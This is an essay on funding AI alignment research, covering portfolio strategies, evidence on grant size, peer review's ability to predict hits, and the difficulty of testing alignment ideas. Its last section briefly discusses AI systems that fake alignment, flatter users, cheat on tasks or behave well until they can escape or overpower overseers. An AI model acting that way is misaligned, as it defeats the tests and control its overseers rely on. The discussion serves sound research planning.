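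Attempts to finance risky medical research have run into the same difficulty. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (Savona, Alberini et al., 2023) describes "megafunds" that would hold many candidate drugs at once and borrow against the whole collection. Each candidate takes years, costs a lot at the start and will probably fail, but pays extremely well if it works. In areas such as cancer and rare genetic diseases, pooling makes the collection safe enough for ordinary investors. The approach looks difficult for Alzheimer's disease, where the chance of failure is extremely high and there are too few viable and sufficiently different projects. Savona and colleagues suggest that only a well-funded body with a social purpose, such as a government agency, may be able to support that research.

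### Continuing only what works

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson considered a developer choosing among rival designs. Early estimates of how well each design will turn out are unreliable, but they improve as work proceeds. Nelson proposed starting several designs, carrying them to a review point and continuing with the best. This makes most sense when early work costs little compared with full development and reveals a lot, and when the designs differ enough that one may succeed where another fails.

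What a funder can achieve with $20 million depends heavily on the review. Suppose 2 per cent of ideas are sound, and a sound idea needs $2 million of development to become a hit. Developing ten ideas picked at random would use the whole budget and give an 18.3 per cent chance of including a sound one. If the funder instead made 100 grants of $200,000, they would probably include a sound idea but have no money left to develop it.

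A third funder spends $10 million on fifty first grants of $200,000 and keeps the other $10 million to develop five of the ideas. If the funder can always tell from the first grants which ideas are sound, it has a 64 per cent chance of a hit. If it learns nothing from them, the five are a random choice and the chance is under 10 per cent, about half that of the first funder, who does no testing. The two plans break even when a sound idea has about a one in five chance of reaching the final five, compared with one in ten if the five are picked at random. The review can therefore miss most of the sound ideas and still be worth its cost.

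Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out the best order for trying options one at a time. Each option costs something to investigate, investigation reveals its value, and the searcher uses only the best one found. Weitzman gave every option a score z. A searcher who already had a prize worth z would be indifferent between stopping there and paying to investigate that option with the prize as a fallback. The searcher should start with the highest-scoring option and stop once the best one found is worth more than every remaining score.

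Suppose two projects each cost $1 million to investigate. One is certain to be worth $10 million. The other has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $60 million and is otherwise worthless. A funder who could try only one should take the safe project, which is worth $9 million after costs against $5 million for the risky one. Their scores reverse that order:

- For the safe project, 1 = 10 − z, so z = 9.
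- For the risky project, 1 = 0.1 × (60 − z), so z = 50.

The funder should try the risky project first. If it succeeds, there is no need to investigate the safe one, and if it fails, the safe one is still available. This order is worth $13.1 million on average and the reverse order $13 million, because trying the risky project first gives a 10 per cent chance of saving the second $1 million. The advantage is small here, but in general a low average doesn't count heavily against an uncertain option, because the funder can abandon it if the results are bad.

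Savona and colleagues describe a fund that ranks projects by a score and pairs risky "lead" projects with less risky backups. The fund accepts a lower expected return in exchange for a reserve that can pay for later development.

Weitzman's rule assumes that investigating an option reveals its true value. A funder that mistakes a worthless alignment method for one worth $60 million will stop searching and discard the safe alternative. The rule also assumes there is time to try options one at a time. A funder that expects dangerous systems within a few years may have to pay for several attempts at once, as Nelson proposed, even though some will prove unnecessary.

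### How much screening changes the answer

Small bets look worse if the funder can rank proposals in advance, because the hundredth grant then goes to a weaker idea than the tenth. In the best-result version of the $20 million example, ten large grants match 100 small ones only if each large grant has an 18.3 per cent chance of a hit, about nine times the 2 per cent chance of a small one. Better selection and extra money could together supply almost all of that increase if the ten best proposals are three times as promising as the average and ten times the money triples their chances again.

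Neither factor has to be impressive by itself. A grantmaker who thinks hits are unpredictable may still be able to reject proposals that have no chance, and if two thirds of the proposals are hopeless, rejecting them triples the average payoff per grant.

### Evidence from venture portfolios

AngelList's researchers have made the strongest case for owning many start-ups. In simulations covering ten years of seed deals, Othman found that fewer than 10 per cent of investors would beat a fund that backed every credible company, even if they had some skill at picking. The simulations rely on his model of seed returns, in which the average return is infinite. The advice doesn't extend to later rounds, according to Wccftech's *AngelList Research*.

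*How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) gives the figures behind AngelList's finding that investors who held more companies earned higher returns. Among 10,665 investors, almost 90 per cent of those with stakes in 90 or more companies had positive returns, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer, although many of the gains were unrealised. Each additional company was associated with a median annual return about 0.09 percentage points higher and an average annual return about 0.07 points higher. Portfolio size explained only about a fifth of the variation between the groups.

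Any skewed distribution would produce a rising median. Koh and Othman took the rising average as evidence for a stronger claim, that the average is infinite, as in Othman's model. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they averaged annual rates of return, and heavy losses pull that average down sharply. For example, if an investment is equally likely to return nothing or four times the money after five years, people who make one such investment earn either −100 per cent or about 32 per cent a year, an average of −34 per cent. People who hold hundreds of them roughly double their money and earn about 15 per cent a year. The average rate of return rises with the number of holdings even though the expected final sum is the same for everyone.

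Falling costs have had a clearer effect on how venture investors behave. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines what happened after Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, which made some kinds of company much cheaper to start. In the affected industries, investors moved towards a "spray and pray" strategy, putting a little money into more start-ups, supervising them less and abandoning more of them. The strategy worked where a small experiment revealed a lot about a company's prospects. It also shifted innovation away from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and reveal less.

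That finding is a problem for copying the venture-capital model in alignment research. A new way to detect deception in an existing AI model may show promise after a few months of work, but a new theory of what makes an agent safe probably won't. A funder who made many small grants and kept funding only the projects with quick results would tend to drop the theory.

Venture investors also seem to be poor at deciding which of their chosen companies deserve the most money. Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, analysed more than 15,000 seed investments. He shuffled each investor's cheques among the companies they had chosen 1,000 times and compared the results with the real portfolio. Of 56 investors with enough deals both before and after 2020, only three did clearly better than their shuffled portfolios in both periods. Investors' largest cheques beat their typical ones by about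 1 per cent on average. Their smallest did best, probably because the most sought-after start-ups let each investor put in only a little. Philanthropists don't face this limit on promising grants, so the success of small cheques is no argument for small grants. Investors' failure to size cheques well is more relevant, since it suggests that equal stakes may lose little.

According to Klement (2026), in *Do venture capitalists beat a random benchmark?*, Max Sina Knicker, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Michael Benzaquen compared thousands of deals by American venture funds with randomly chosen investments and found no statistical difference in performance. If the random picks came from companies that had already attracted investors, though, those investors had screened them, and the result is weak evidence about funding everyone who asks.

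Othman himself rejected universal funding. In a passage of his study that the OC Startup Council quotes, he warns that it would create a huge number of money-losing ventures that would not otherwise have existed. An alignment funder known to support almost any unusual framing could likewise expect a huge number of poor projects that would not otherwise have been proposed.

### Evidence on the size of research grants

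Studies of scientists give the most direct evidence on whether money has diminishing returns. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who won grants from the same national council in 2002. They assumed that impact follows

I = a × F^b

where F is funding, a is a constant and b measures returns to scale. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact. If b is below 1, two small grants do more in total than one large one.

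For the number of very highly cited papers, b was 0.22 in animal biology and chemistry and 0.43 in ecology and evolution. The result was less clear for total citations, where the data could not rule out a b of 1 in any of the three fields. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers.

Fortin and Currie distinguished two goals, the total impact of all grantees and the number of major discoveries, and small grants did well on both. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect a best paper with 58 per cent more citations than that of someone with an average grant. But that paper had, on average, 14 per cent fewer citations than the most cited paper from two researchers with average grants, and the pair produced 20 per cent more papers that were highly cited.

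Their estimates allow a rough calculation for the $20 million budget. If b is between 0.22 and 0.43, making a grant ten times larger raises its chance of a hit from 2 per cent to between 3.3 and 5.4 per cent. Ten large grants then have a 29 to 42 per cent chance of producing at least one hit, less than half the chance for 100 small ones. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because the Canadian grants were much smaller and highly cited papers are far more common than breakthroughs.

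Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 researchers in Québec over about fifteen years and also found diminishing returns. For papers in the top tenth by citations, b was about 0.24 in both health research and the natural sciences and engineering, and 0.08 in the social sciences. The twenty best-funded natural scientists and engineers received 40 times as much funding as their colleagues, published five times as many papers and had slightly lower citation rates.

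However, much depends on a few unusual people. When Mongeon and colleagues removed the statistical outliers, b for highly cited papers in the natural sciences and engineering rose to 1.22. At that value, ten times the money would raise a 2 per cent chance to about 33 per cent, and ten large grants would easily beat 100 small ones. The outliers included the twenty best-funded researchers in each field. Many of them held senior administrative posts, and some may have lent their names to applications for research that other people did. Leaving them out may give a fairer picture of working scientists, but it also removes the largest grants, which are the ones at issue.

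Neither study assigned money at random. Councils give more to researchers they consider better, which should make large grants look more productive than they are, so the finding of diminishing returns is more convincing. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose grants increased did not, on average, have more impact afterward. But citations leave out much of what a large grant may pay for, including trained students, patents and social benefits.

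*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* makes the case for concentrating funding. Scientists differ greatly in productivity, and past performance predicts future performance well, so equal shares may discourage the best of them. A large centre can build equipment and databases that many teams use. Small groups may also lack the critical mass to change how a field works. The evidence for critical mass is modest. According to *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, research groups appear to need about five to eight members, but there is no conclusive evidence that growing further makes them more productive per person.

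The calculation could still be wrong if some ideas need a minimum amount of funding. A grant of $200,000 can't support five to eight people for long. If an idea needs such a team, or the computing power to train a large model, its chance of success on a small grant may be close to zero instead of 2 per cent, and making more small grants won't help.

Grant size may also affect which projects researchers choose. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Those offered smaller grants leaned towards work unrelated to their current projects, while those offered larger grants leaned towards expanding those projects. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. All the effects were small, as changing a grant's size or length by 15 to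 30 per cent moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

Myers and Tham also discuss a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues that points the other way. It compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive, with others funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The Hughes scientists changed direction more often and produced more hits and more flops. It is hard to tell whether this was due to the money, the time, the freedom or the way the institute chose them.

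### Is alignment a best-result problem?

AE Studio's argument that trying many ideas raises the odds that one succeeds depends on one success being enough. There is good reason to think it is, because others can easily copy a method. If one team discovered how to train an advanced system so that it reliably did what its designers intended, every developer could use the discovery, and a second solution to the same problem would add little. A funder who sees alignment this way should want projects that rest on as many separate assumptions as possible, because the number of separate assumptions largely determines the chance that at least one project works.

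But a developer can use the best method only after identifying it. If 100 grants yield two sound methods and five unsound ones that look equally convincing, a developer choosing at random has a two in seven chance of picking a sound one. Each additional grant raises the chance that a sound method exists, but may also produce another unsound one that looks convincing. This problem is smaller when the methods' benefits add up, because a developer can adopt several without first knowing which is best.

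The summing view starts from the idea that AI systems go wrong in many ways, and that researchers make them safer one fix at a time. Safeguards can also work in layers. If each one stops half of the dangerous actions that get past the others, one safeguard lets through 50 per cent, two let through 25 per cent and three 12.5 per cent. The second safeguard stops half as many as the first, which is still a lot. If it misses exactly the same actions as the first, it adds nothing, and the problem becomes a best-result problem again. On this view a funder needn't insist on breakthroughs, and should ask whether ten times the money would produce ten times the improvement.

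The odds are worse if a safe system needs several successes at once, such as a training method, a way to check the result and a way to keep control if the check fails. A funder who divides the 100 small grants among these three parts has about a 12 per cent chance of at least one hit in each, compared with 86.7 per cent when any single hit will do. A promising grant in a neglected part could then be worth more than a more promising one in a part that already has a solution.

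People's answers tend to depend on how they see alignment. Someone who thinks it has one central unsolved difficulty will look for the idea that resolves it. Someone who treats it as engineering will value steady improvements, and may be happy to give large grants to teams that already produce them. A funder who wants to support unusual framings without committing to one has to divide the budget before knowing which kind of payoff to expect. Spreading the first grants across different assumptions makes sense under either view, provided each grant is large enough to test the idea properly.

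## Can reviewers pick the hits in other sciences?

The second premise of the venture argument is that nobody can reliably pick the winners beforehand. Alignment research has no agreed list of winners to check this against, but biomedicine comes close. Public agencies there have scored proposals for decades, and anyone can look up the papers, citations and patents that followed. Citations are a poor measure of value, but they let researchers compare reviewers' expectations with the results.

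### Scores and results at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of biomedical research in the world. Panels of scientists score the applications, and the agency turns each score into a percentile rank among the applications the panel considered. A percentile of 5 puts an application among the best 5 per cent. The agency's institutes generally fund applications in order of percentile until the money runs out. In 2013 they funded only 14 per cent of applications.

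In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 standard NIH research grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same panel had considered in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. They needed these controls because a panel that simply favored well-known applicants would otherwise have seemed good at judging proposals.

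The table shows what Li and Agha's estimates predict for a grant scored about 10 percentile points worse than an otherwise similar one.

| Result of the grant | Predicted difference |
|---|---|
| Papers | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 16% fewer |
| Papers in the top 1% | 19% fewer |
| Papers in the top 0.1% | 22% fewer |
| Patents | 14% fewer |

Scores therefore predicted the most successful papers better than they predicted ordinary output. Almost all of this predictive power was at the very top of the ranking. Grants with percentiles near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 per cent than grants at the 10th percentile, a large gap given that the average grant produced only about 0.05 such papers. Grants at the 20th and 30th percentiles produced almost the same number. The scores also did not help to predict which funded grants would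 lead to papers that hardly anyone cited. The economist Lars Lefgren, quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, took the study as good news and a sign that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the percentile explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than the others, but among the rest the scores were nearly useless for distinguishing grants.

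Fang and colleagues also split the grants at the median number of citations. If someone drew one grant at random from each half, the more cited grant would have the better percentile about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17 per cent produced no citations. Two earlier studies of single NIH institutes, one covering over 400 grant renewals and the other 1,492 grants, found no correlation between percentile and output.

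### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each extra percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference went with about 96 fewer, a third of the 291 citations that the average grant in Li and Agha's sample received. The percentile still explains very little of the variation because grants with identical scores differ by hundreds of citations. Following the scores is therefore worthwhile for a funder who makes thousands of grants, even though they are almost no help in choosing between two good proposals.

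The figure of 96 is probably too high, however. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. Li and Agha could adjust for the year of the award, which Fang and colleagues could not, so their estimate of about 15 per cent for ten percentile points is more reliable.

Splitting grants at the median also hides the results that matter most to a hits-based funder. The median in that sample was about 128 citations, so a grant with 130 counts the same as one with 10,000. If reviewers were good at spotting grants that reach 10,000, that skill would barely affect the result of this test.

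The narrow range of scores also lowers the correlation. If scores and later results both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the correlation among the best-scored fifth would be only about 0.2, because the panel has already used much of its information in choosing that fifth. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09 among grants in the top fifth, which would correspond to roughly 0.19 among all applicants. Citations don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that reviewers know more than the 1 per cent figure implies, though still not very much.

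Neither study can show what would have become of the proposals that the NIH rejected. Li and Agha deliberately left them out because a grant helps a scientist to publish, so comparing funded proposals with rejected ones would mix up the panel's judgement with the effect of the money. They thought it unlikely that the agency systematically rejects the best ideas, since among funded grants, those with better scores tended to produce more hits, but this extrapolates from funded proposals to rejected ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, so some that would have become hits may never have been carried out.

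Li and Agha's data contain one hint about those projects. About 1 per cent of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH officials had funded them out of turn. These grants did better than their scores predicted. Holden Karnofsky, who wanted hits-based grants to rest on the conviction of one well-informed person, would have expected this. But the officials rarely made such exceptions, presumably only when they had strong reasons, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do if they chose every grant.

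The wider literature is closer to Fang and colleagues' view. In *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of grant competitions and found that scores had a weak or no relationship with later publications and citations. Reviewers of the same proposal agreed little, and sometimes not at all. In one comparison, the best rejected applicants had more citation impact than the winners. Because this compares all the winners with only the strongest rejected applicants, it shows that panels miss good people, but not that they choose worse than chance.

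### Are unusual ideas more likely to become hits?

Reviewers might judge ordinary proposals fairly well but strange ones badly, and advocates of many small bets most want to fund the strange ones. How much this would matter depends on whether strange ideas produce more hits.

In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave it a higher score if the journals came from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of papers made any new combination. Wang and colleagues classed a paper as highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent for its field, and tracked citations to all the papers for 14 years.

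The spread of citations was 15 per cent wider for highly novel papers than for comparable papers with no new combinations. Highly novel papers also had 40 per cent higher odds of being among the top 1 per cent most cited in their field and year. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of reaching that level, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.4 per cent, so a funder who chose papers for novelty alone would still pick one outside the top 1 per cent more than 98 times in 100.

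Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18 per cent lower, and their advantage came mainly from citations in other fields. Wang and colleagues concluded that the usual practice of counting citations over two or three years is biased against novel research.

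The delay also weakens the evidence from the NIH. Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, so a grant awarded in 2008 had at most five years to gather them. If reviewers marked down an unusual project and other scientists took ten years to appreciate it, the data would make the reviewers look right.

Citing an unusual combination of journals is only one kind of novelty. A paper can overturn a field's accepted beliefs while citing the usual journals, and an odd mixture of citations doesn't guarantee a new idea.

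### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition on endocrine-related disease at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or what anyone else thought of them. Much of the variation in scores was noise. Differences between proposals explained 26 per cent of it, and differences between reviewers explained 19 per cent.

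Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. A reviewer at the greatest intellectual distance from a proposal, measured by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's papers, scored it about one point higher than a reviewer at the shortest distance. Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals at random, so distance itself probably caused the difference. They think close experts see more of a proposal's flaws, and some of their evidence suggests that these experts also rank the best proposals more meaningfully than a larger, less expert group does.

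They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjustments for the applicant's record, the topic and the form of the proposal, the expected score of the most novel proposal was 2.7 points lower than that of the least novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty, and a little novelty raised scores.

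The penalty for novelty is much less certain than the effect of distance. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 pairings of reviewer and proposal, all for applicants from within the university. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrank to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers also cannot assign novelty to proposals at random, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledged that very novel proposals might be worse on average. In that case, a reviewer asked for the likely benefit would be right to mark them down, though a funder looking for hits might still want them.

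Averaging reviewers' scores can add to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks. A proposal with scores of 10, 9 and 2 averages 7 and loses to one with three scores of 7.5, even though two of its three reviewers thought it outstanding.

### Funders that ask for risk

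The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. The ERC gave its panels full control over whom to fund, told them not to avoid risk, and offered five-year grants averaging about €2 million. If reviewers were cautious only because of their instructions, the ERC's panels should not have been cautious.

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied the council's first competitions, from 2007 to 2013, which drew about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400. They applied the measure of novel journal combinations to applicants' earlier papers. Applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win, and the penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The penalty held even among applicants with a paper in the top 1 per cent by citations, so the panels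 weren't simply avoiding researchers with weak records.

Winning a grant did little to make researchers bolder. Established scientists showed no significant change in the novelty of their work. Younger winners did more novel work than applicants who had failed at the final stage, but this was partly because the unsuccessful applicants became more cautious. Veugelers and colleagues suspected that these applicants had learned that risk is not rewarded and were preparing to apply again.

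Their measure describes applicants rather than proposals, and a researcher with an unusual past may submit a conventional plan. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), replaces "risky" in the title with "novel", which is closer to what they measured. Science|Business' *Viewpoint novel ideas bold bets* defends the panels. It cites successes such as a prototype quantum internet that grew out of the council's grants, and argues that the scientists the council funds do well compared with the research community. Both claims could be true alongside the penalty, since a panel can choose excellent people and still reject too many unusual ones.

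Overwork may be part of the reason. According to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, the analysis found that panels took shortcuts because they had so many proposals. Schweiger and colleagues note that the bias arose mainly in the first round, when panel members saw only a short description of the project and the applicant's CV.

Other funders show a similar pattern. In a leading Swiss programme, according to *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), scientists with novel records were more likely to apply but received lower ratings and fewer grants. Veugelers and colleagues describe French programmes for new areas of research in which such scientists applied more often but were no more likely to win. They also describe an American scheme for high-risk research in which officials could approve grants without outside review. The officials were still cautious and spent only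 a small part of the money available, although some of the projects they funded had transformative results.

### Choosing people and waiting

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people rather than projects and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that its scientists produced more hits and more flops than their NIH-funded peers.

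According to *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog account of the research by Guild of Scientific Troubadours, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 life scientists whom the institute began to support between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and 92 who held a special NIH award for highly promising projects. Using results up to 2006, they counted papers in the top 5 per cent and top 1 per cent by citations, and used how often scientists took up new keywords to judge whether they were exploring new ground.

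Comparing the Hughes scientists with people of similar accomplishment addresses the objection that the institute merely picks stars, but it can't account for qualities that a publication record doesn't show, such as ambition or a good unpublished idea. The institute's selectors may have noticed these in an application or an interview. If they did, part of the result is evidence that good judges can pick hits, and the long grants explain less of it. Only awarding the grants at random among equally suitable candidates could separate these explanations.

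If the institute had only chosen better scientists, they should have produced fewer flops than their peers. The Hughes scientists produced more hits and more flops, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks, either because the grants allowed it or because the institute had chosen people inclined to take them.

Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a commentator's review, calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that HHMI supports a narrow elite. Azoulay himself was unsure how far the model could grow.

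The Hughes result is awkward for the venture model whichever explanation is right. The institute makes a few large commitments to carefully chosen people and keeps funding them when early results are bad, whereas a venture investor would stop. A funder who copied the investor might cut off the scientists whose later hits made the Hughes programme look good.

### Forecasting without reviewers

If panels are poor forecasters, computer analysis of the whole literature might do better, and it has had some success in predicting which topics will grow. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a study by Khanbayov and Kurban that fixed its criteria on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics it picked, 27 per cent met the test, against 13.5 per cent of all topics. Researchers at the NIH have found a pattern in citation networks that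 appeared, on average, more than five years before the papers announcing 21 prize-winning breakthroughs. They already knew which discoveries had won prizes, so this does not show that the pattern could have identified them in advance.

Gracia's October 2026 preprint compares his forecasting program with eight European and American research funders. He calls a topic a champion if the number of medical papers on it triples within three years and reaches at least 100. About 71 per cent of the program's choices became champions. The rate was 21 to 36 per cent for the twenty topics that appeared most often in each funder's grants, and 22 per cent for topics drawn at random from the program's candidates.

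This is weak evidence against the funders. Gracia, the sole author, works for a company that has not published how the program works, and he developed it knowing which topics had grown. He describes the comparison with funders as exploratory and warns that matching topics by exact name may put grant texts at a disadvantage. A topic that already appears in many grants may also be too large to triple. Most importantly, a fashionable topic can grow quickly without producing anything valuable. Gracia has sealed six sets of predictions to check in 2029 and 2030, which will be a much fairer test of the program.

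### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder could ask them only to identify the good ones. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH panels identify the best fifth of applications and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article, argues in full for this "modified lottery". By then, New Zealand's Health Research Council had begun using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

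The case for lotteries rests on the weakness of review rather than on results from lotteries, but Li and Agha's estimates allow a guess at how much a lottery would lose. Suppose an agency can fund a tenth of its applications. Funding the best-ranked tenth gives an average percentile of about 5, and drawing at random from the best-ranked fifth gives about 10. That difference implies about 8 per cent fewer citations and about 12 per cent fewer papers in the top 0.1 per cent. The loss of hits could be larger, because scores are most informative near the very top, where a lottery would ignore them.

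The savings from a lottery may be small. Schweiger and colleagues report that writing a proposal takes 25 to 50 days, so at success rates of 10 to 25 per cent, applicants spend between 100 and 500 working days for each funded project. An Australian study found that applicants bore 85 per cent of the cost of a competition, and reviewing accounted for only 10 per cent. A lottery that still required full proposals would therefore save little. One that accepted two-page applications could save much more, but reviewers would have less information for drawing up the shortlist.

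A lottery among shortlisted proposals wouldn't necessarily help unusual ideas either. It would give a novel proposal ranked in the 18th percentile the same chance as one in the 2nd, but would do nothing for a proposal that never reached the shortlist. At the European Research Council, most of the penalty for novelty came at the shortlisting stage.

Lotteries can also serve as experiments. When chance decides which equally eligible applicants get grants, the agency can measure the effect of a grant by later comparing winners with losers. If it also records the panel's scores before the draw, it can see how well they predict success among a wider range of funded projects than the NIH data contain. Schweiger and colleagues recommend that agencies run experiments on how they make decisions and collect the data needed to judge them.

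## Can anyone recognise an alignment hit before it is tested?

Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health have some skill at picking hits, which researchers learned by waiting a few years and counting citations. Nobody can yet check judgements about alignment ideas this way, because the most important test needs an AI system more capable than any that exists. Choosing among proposals is hard in every science, but in alignment it can also be hard to tell whether a finished project has worked. A funder who copies venture capital needs to know that before paying for the next stage.

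### What would count as a test?

Suppose a start-up sells payroll software to fifty small firms, and forty-five of them renew after a year. An investor still has to guess whether five thousand other firms will want it, but can base that guess on a year of real use by customers who were free to leave and would have noticed if the software had calculated wages wrongly.

An alignment researcher with a year's funding can produce something that looks similar, for example by training a current model with a new method and showing that it gives deceptive answers in 1 per cent of test cases instead of 10 per cent. This is a real improvement for people who use that model, but it is weaker evidence about a more capable system, which might be able to tell a test from real use or might have options that no current model has. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi compares the problem to curing a disease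 that has not appeared yet. Doctors could study similar diseases, but they would have no patients to test a drug on.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to think there is a wide gap between an alignment method working on weaker systems and working on more powerful ones. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all, and others may return after a first patch seemed to remove them. His main example is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He supposes that this problem appears about midway in the natural order of problems, so around half of them would first appear in systems that might already be hiding their faults. Another example is an AI that could actually overpower the people in charge of it. Researchers can set up a toy version of the choice whether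 to do so, but no system can weigh the real choice until it has that power.

Researchers can try to make later problems appear early, for example by building model organisms. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only to the extent that they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find remedies that also work on the real problems. A funder judging the value of such an experiment has to form a view on all three points, but the experiment gives direct evidence only on whether the remedy worked in the laboratory.

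Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepts part of this. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers have toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that they cannot yet meet, so they have plenty to study with ordinary research methods. Christiano conceded that experiments don't clearly show which small problems resemble the real problem.

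*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a post from October 2025, asks whether a developer with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations could use careful trial and error to reach one that accepts correction everywhere. The post treats this as an open question, but still describes an attempt to build a superintelligence that accepts correction as reckless and likely to fail.

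Experiments are probably more useful for some alignment problems than for others. Current models flatter their users, and flattery would be much the same problem in a stronger system, so a fix has a fair chance of carrying over. Good lab results are weaker evidence when the concern is an AI that behaves well only until it can escape control, because such an AI would produce good results too.

### Empirical and conceptual research

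In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how far AI systems could take over alignment research. That depends on whether anyone can judge the results, and he sorted research by how people judge it.

In some areas, researchers track progress with a number. The standard example is a language model's error in predicting the next piece of a text. Research that aims to make AI more powerful has many such numbers, which is one reason people think it is easy to steer. Alignment has a few too, such as how often a model flatters users or cheats on its tasks.

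Most science is less tidy, and biologists and physicists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks they still judge each other's work fairly well, because they can run further experiments and can often check the mathematics. He puts a lot of alignment research, which he calls *empirical*, in this group. If someone claims that a training method makes models more honest, another team can try it on a different model, and can propose and test a rival explanation.

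*Conceptual* research has no experiments or proofs to settle disputes, so people judge claims by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where disagreements last far longer than in the sciences. In alignment, conceptual work includes developing approaches that nobody can test yet, explaining what agency is, and making the overall case that a system is safe.

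Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on which tests are available, and abstract work can sometimes be tested. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the everyday sense, but it isn't conceptual in Carlsmith's sense because it made predictions that scientists could check. Work can also change category as new tests become possible. The 2018 proposal that AI systems should debate each other in front of a human judge began as an argument about machines that did not exist, and better models have since allowed researchers to test some of its claims. A venture investor who backed it in 2018 would have had little evidence to judge it by a year later.

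After a first grant for empirical work, a funder is in roughly the same position as a funder of biology, whose reviewers have modest skill at recognising hits. For conceptual work, the funder has only the opinions of other researchers. Carlsmith points out that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so the verdict of "top experts" depends on who counts as one. In his experience, some people think conceptual work is almost the only kind that matters and others think it is basically irrelevant.

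Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require some conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers can rely mainly on empirical work until they have an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best humans. Even then, someone would have to judge from many experiments whether the system is safe, and no single experiment can confirm that judgement.

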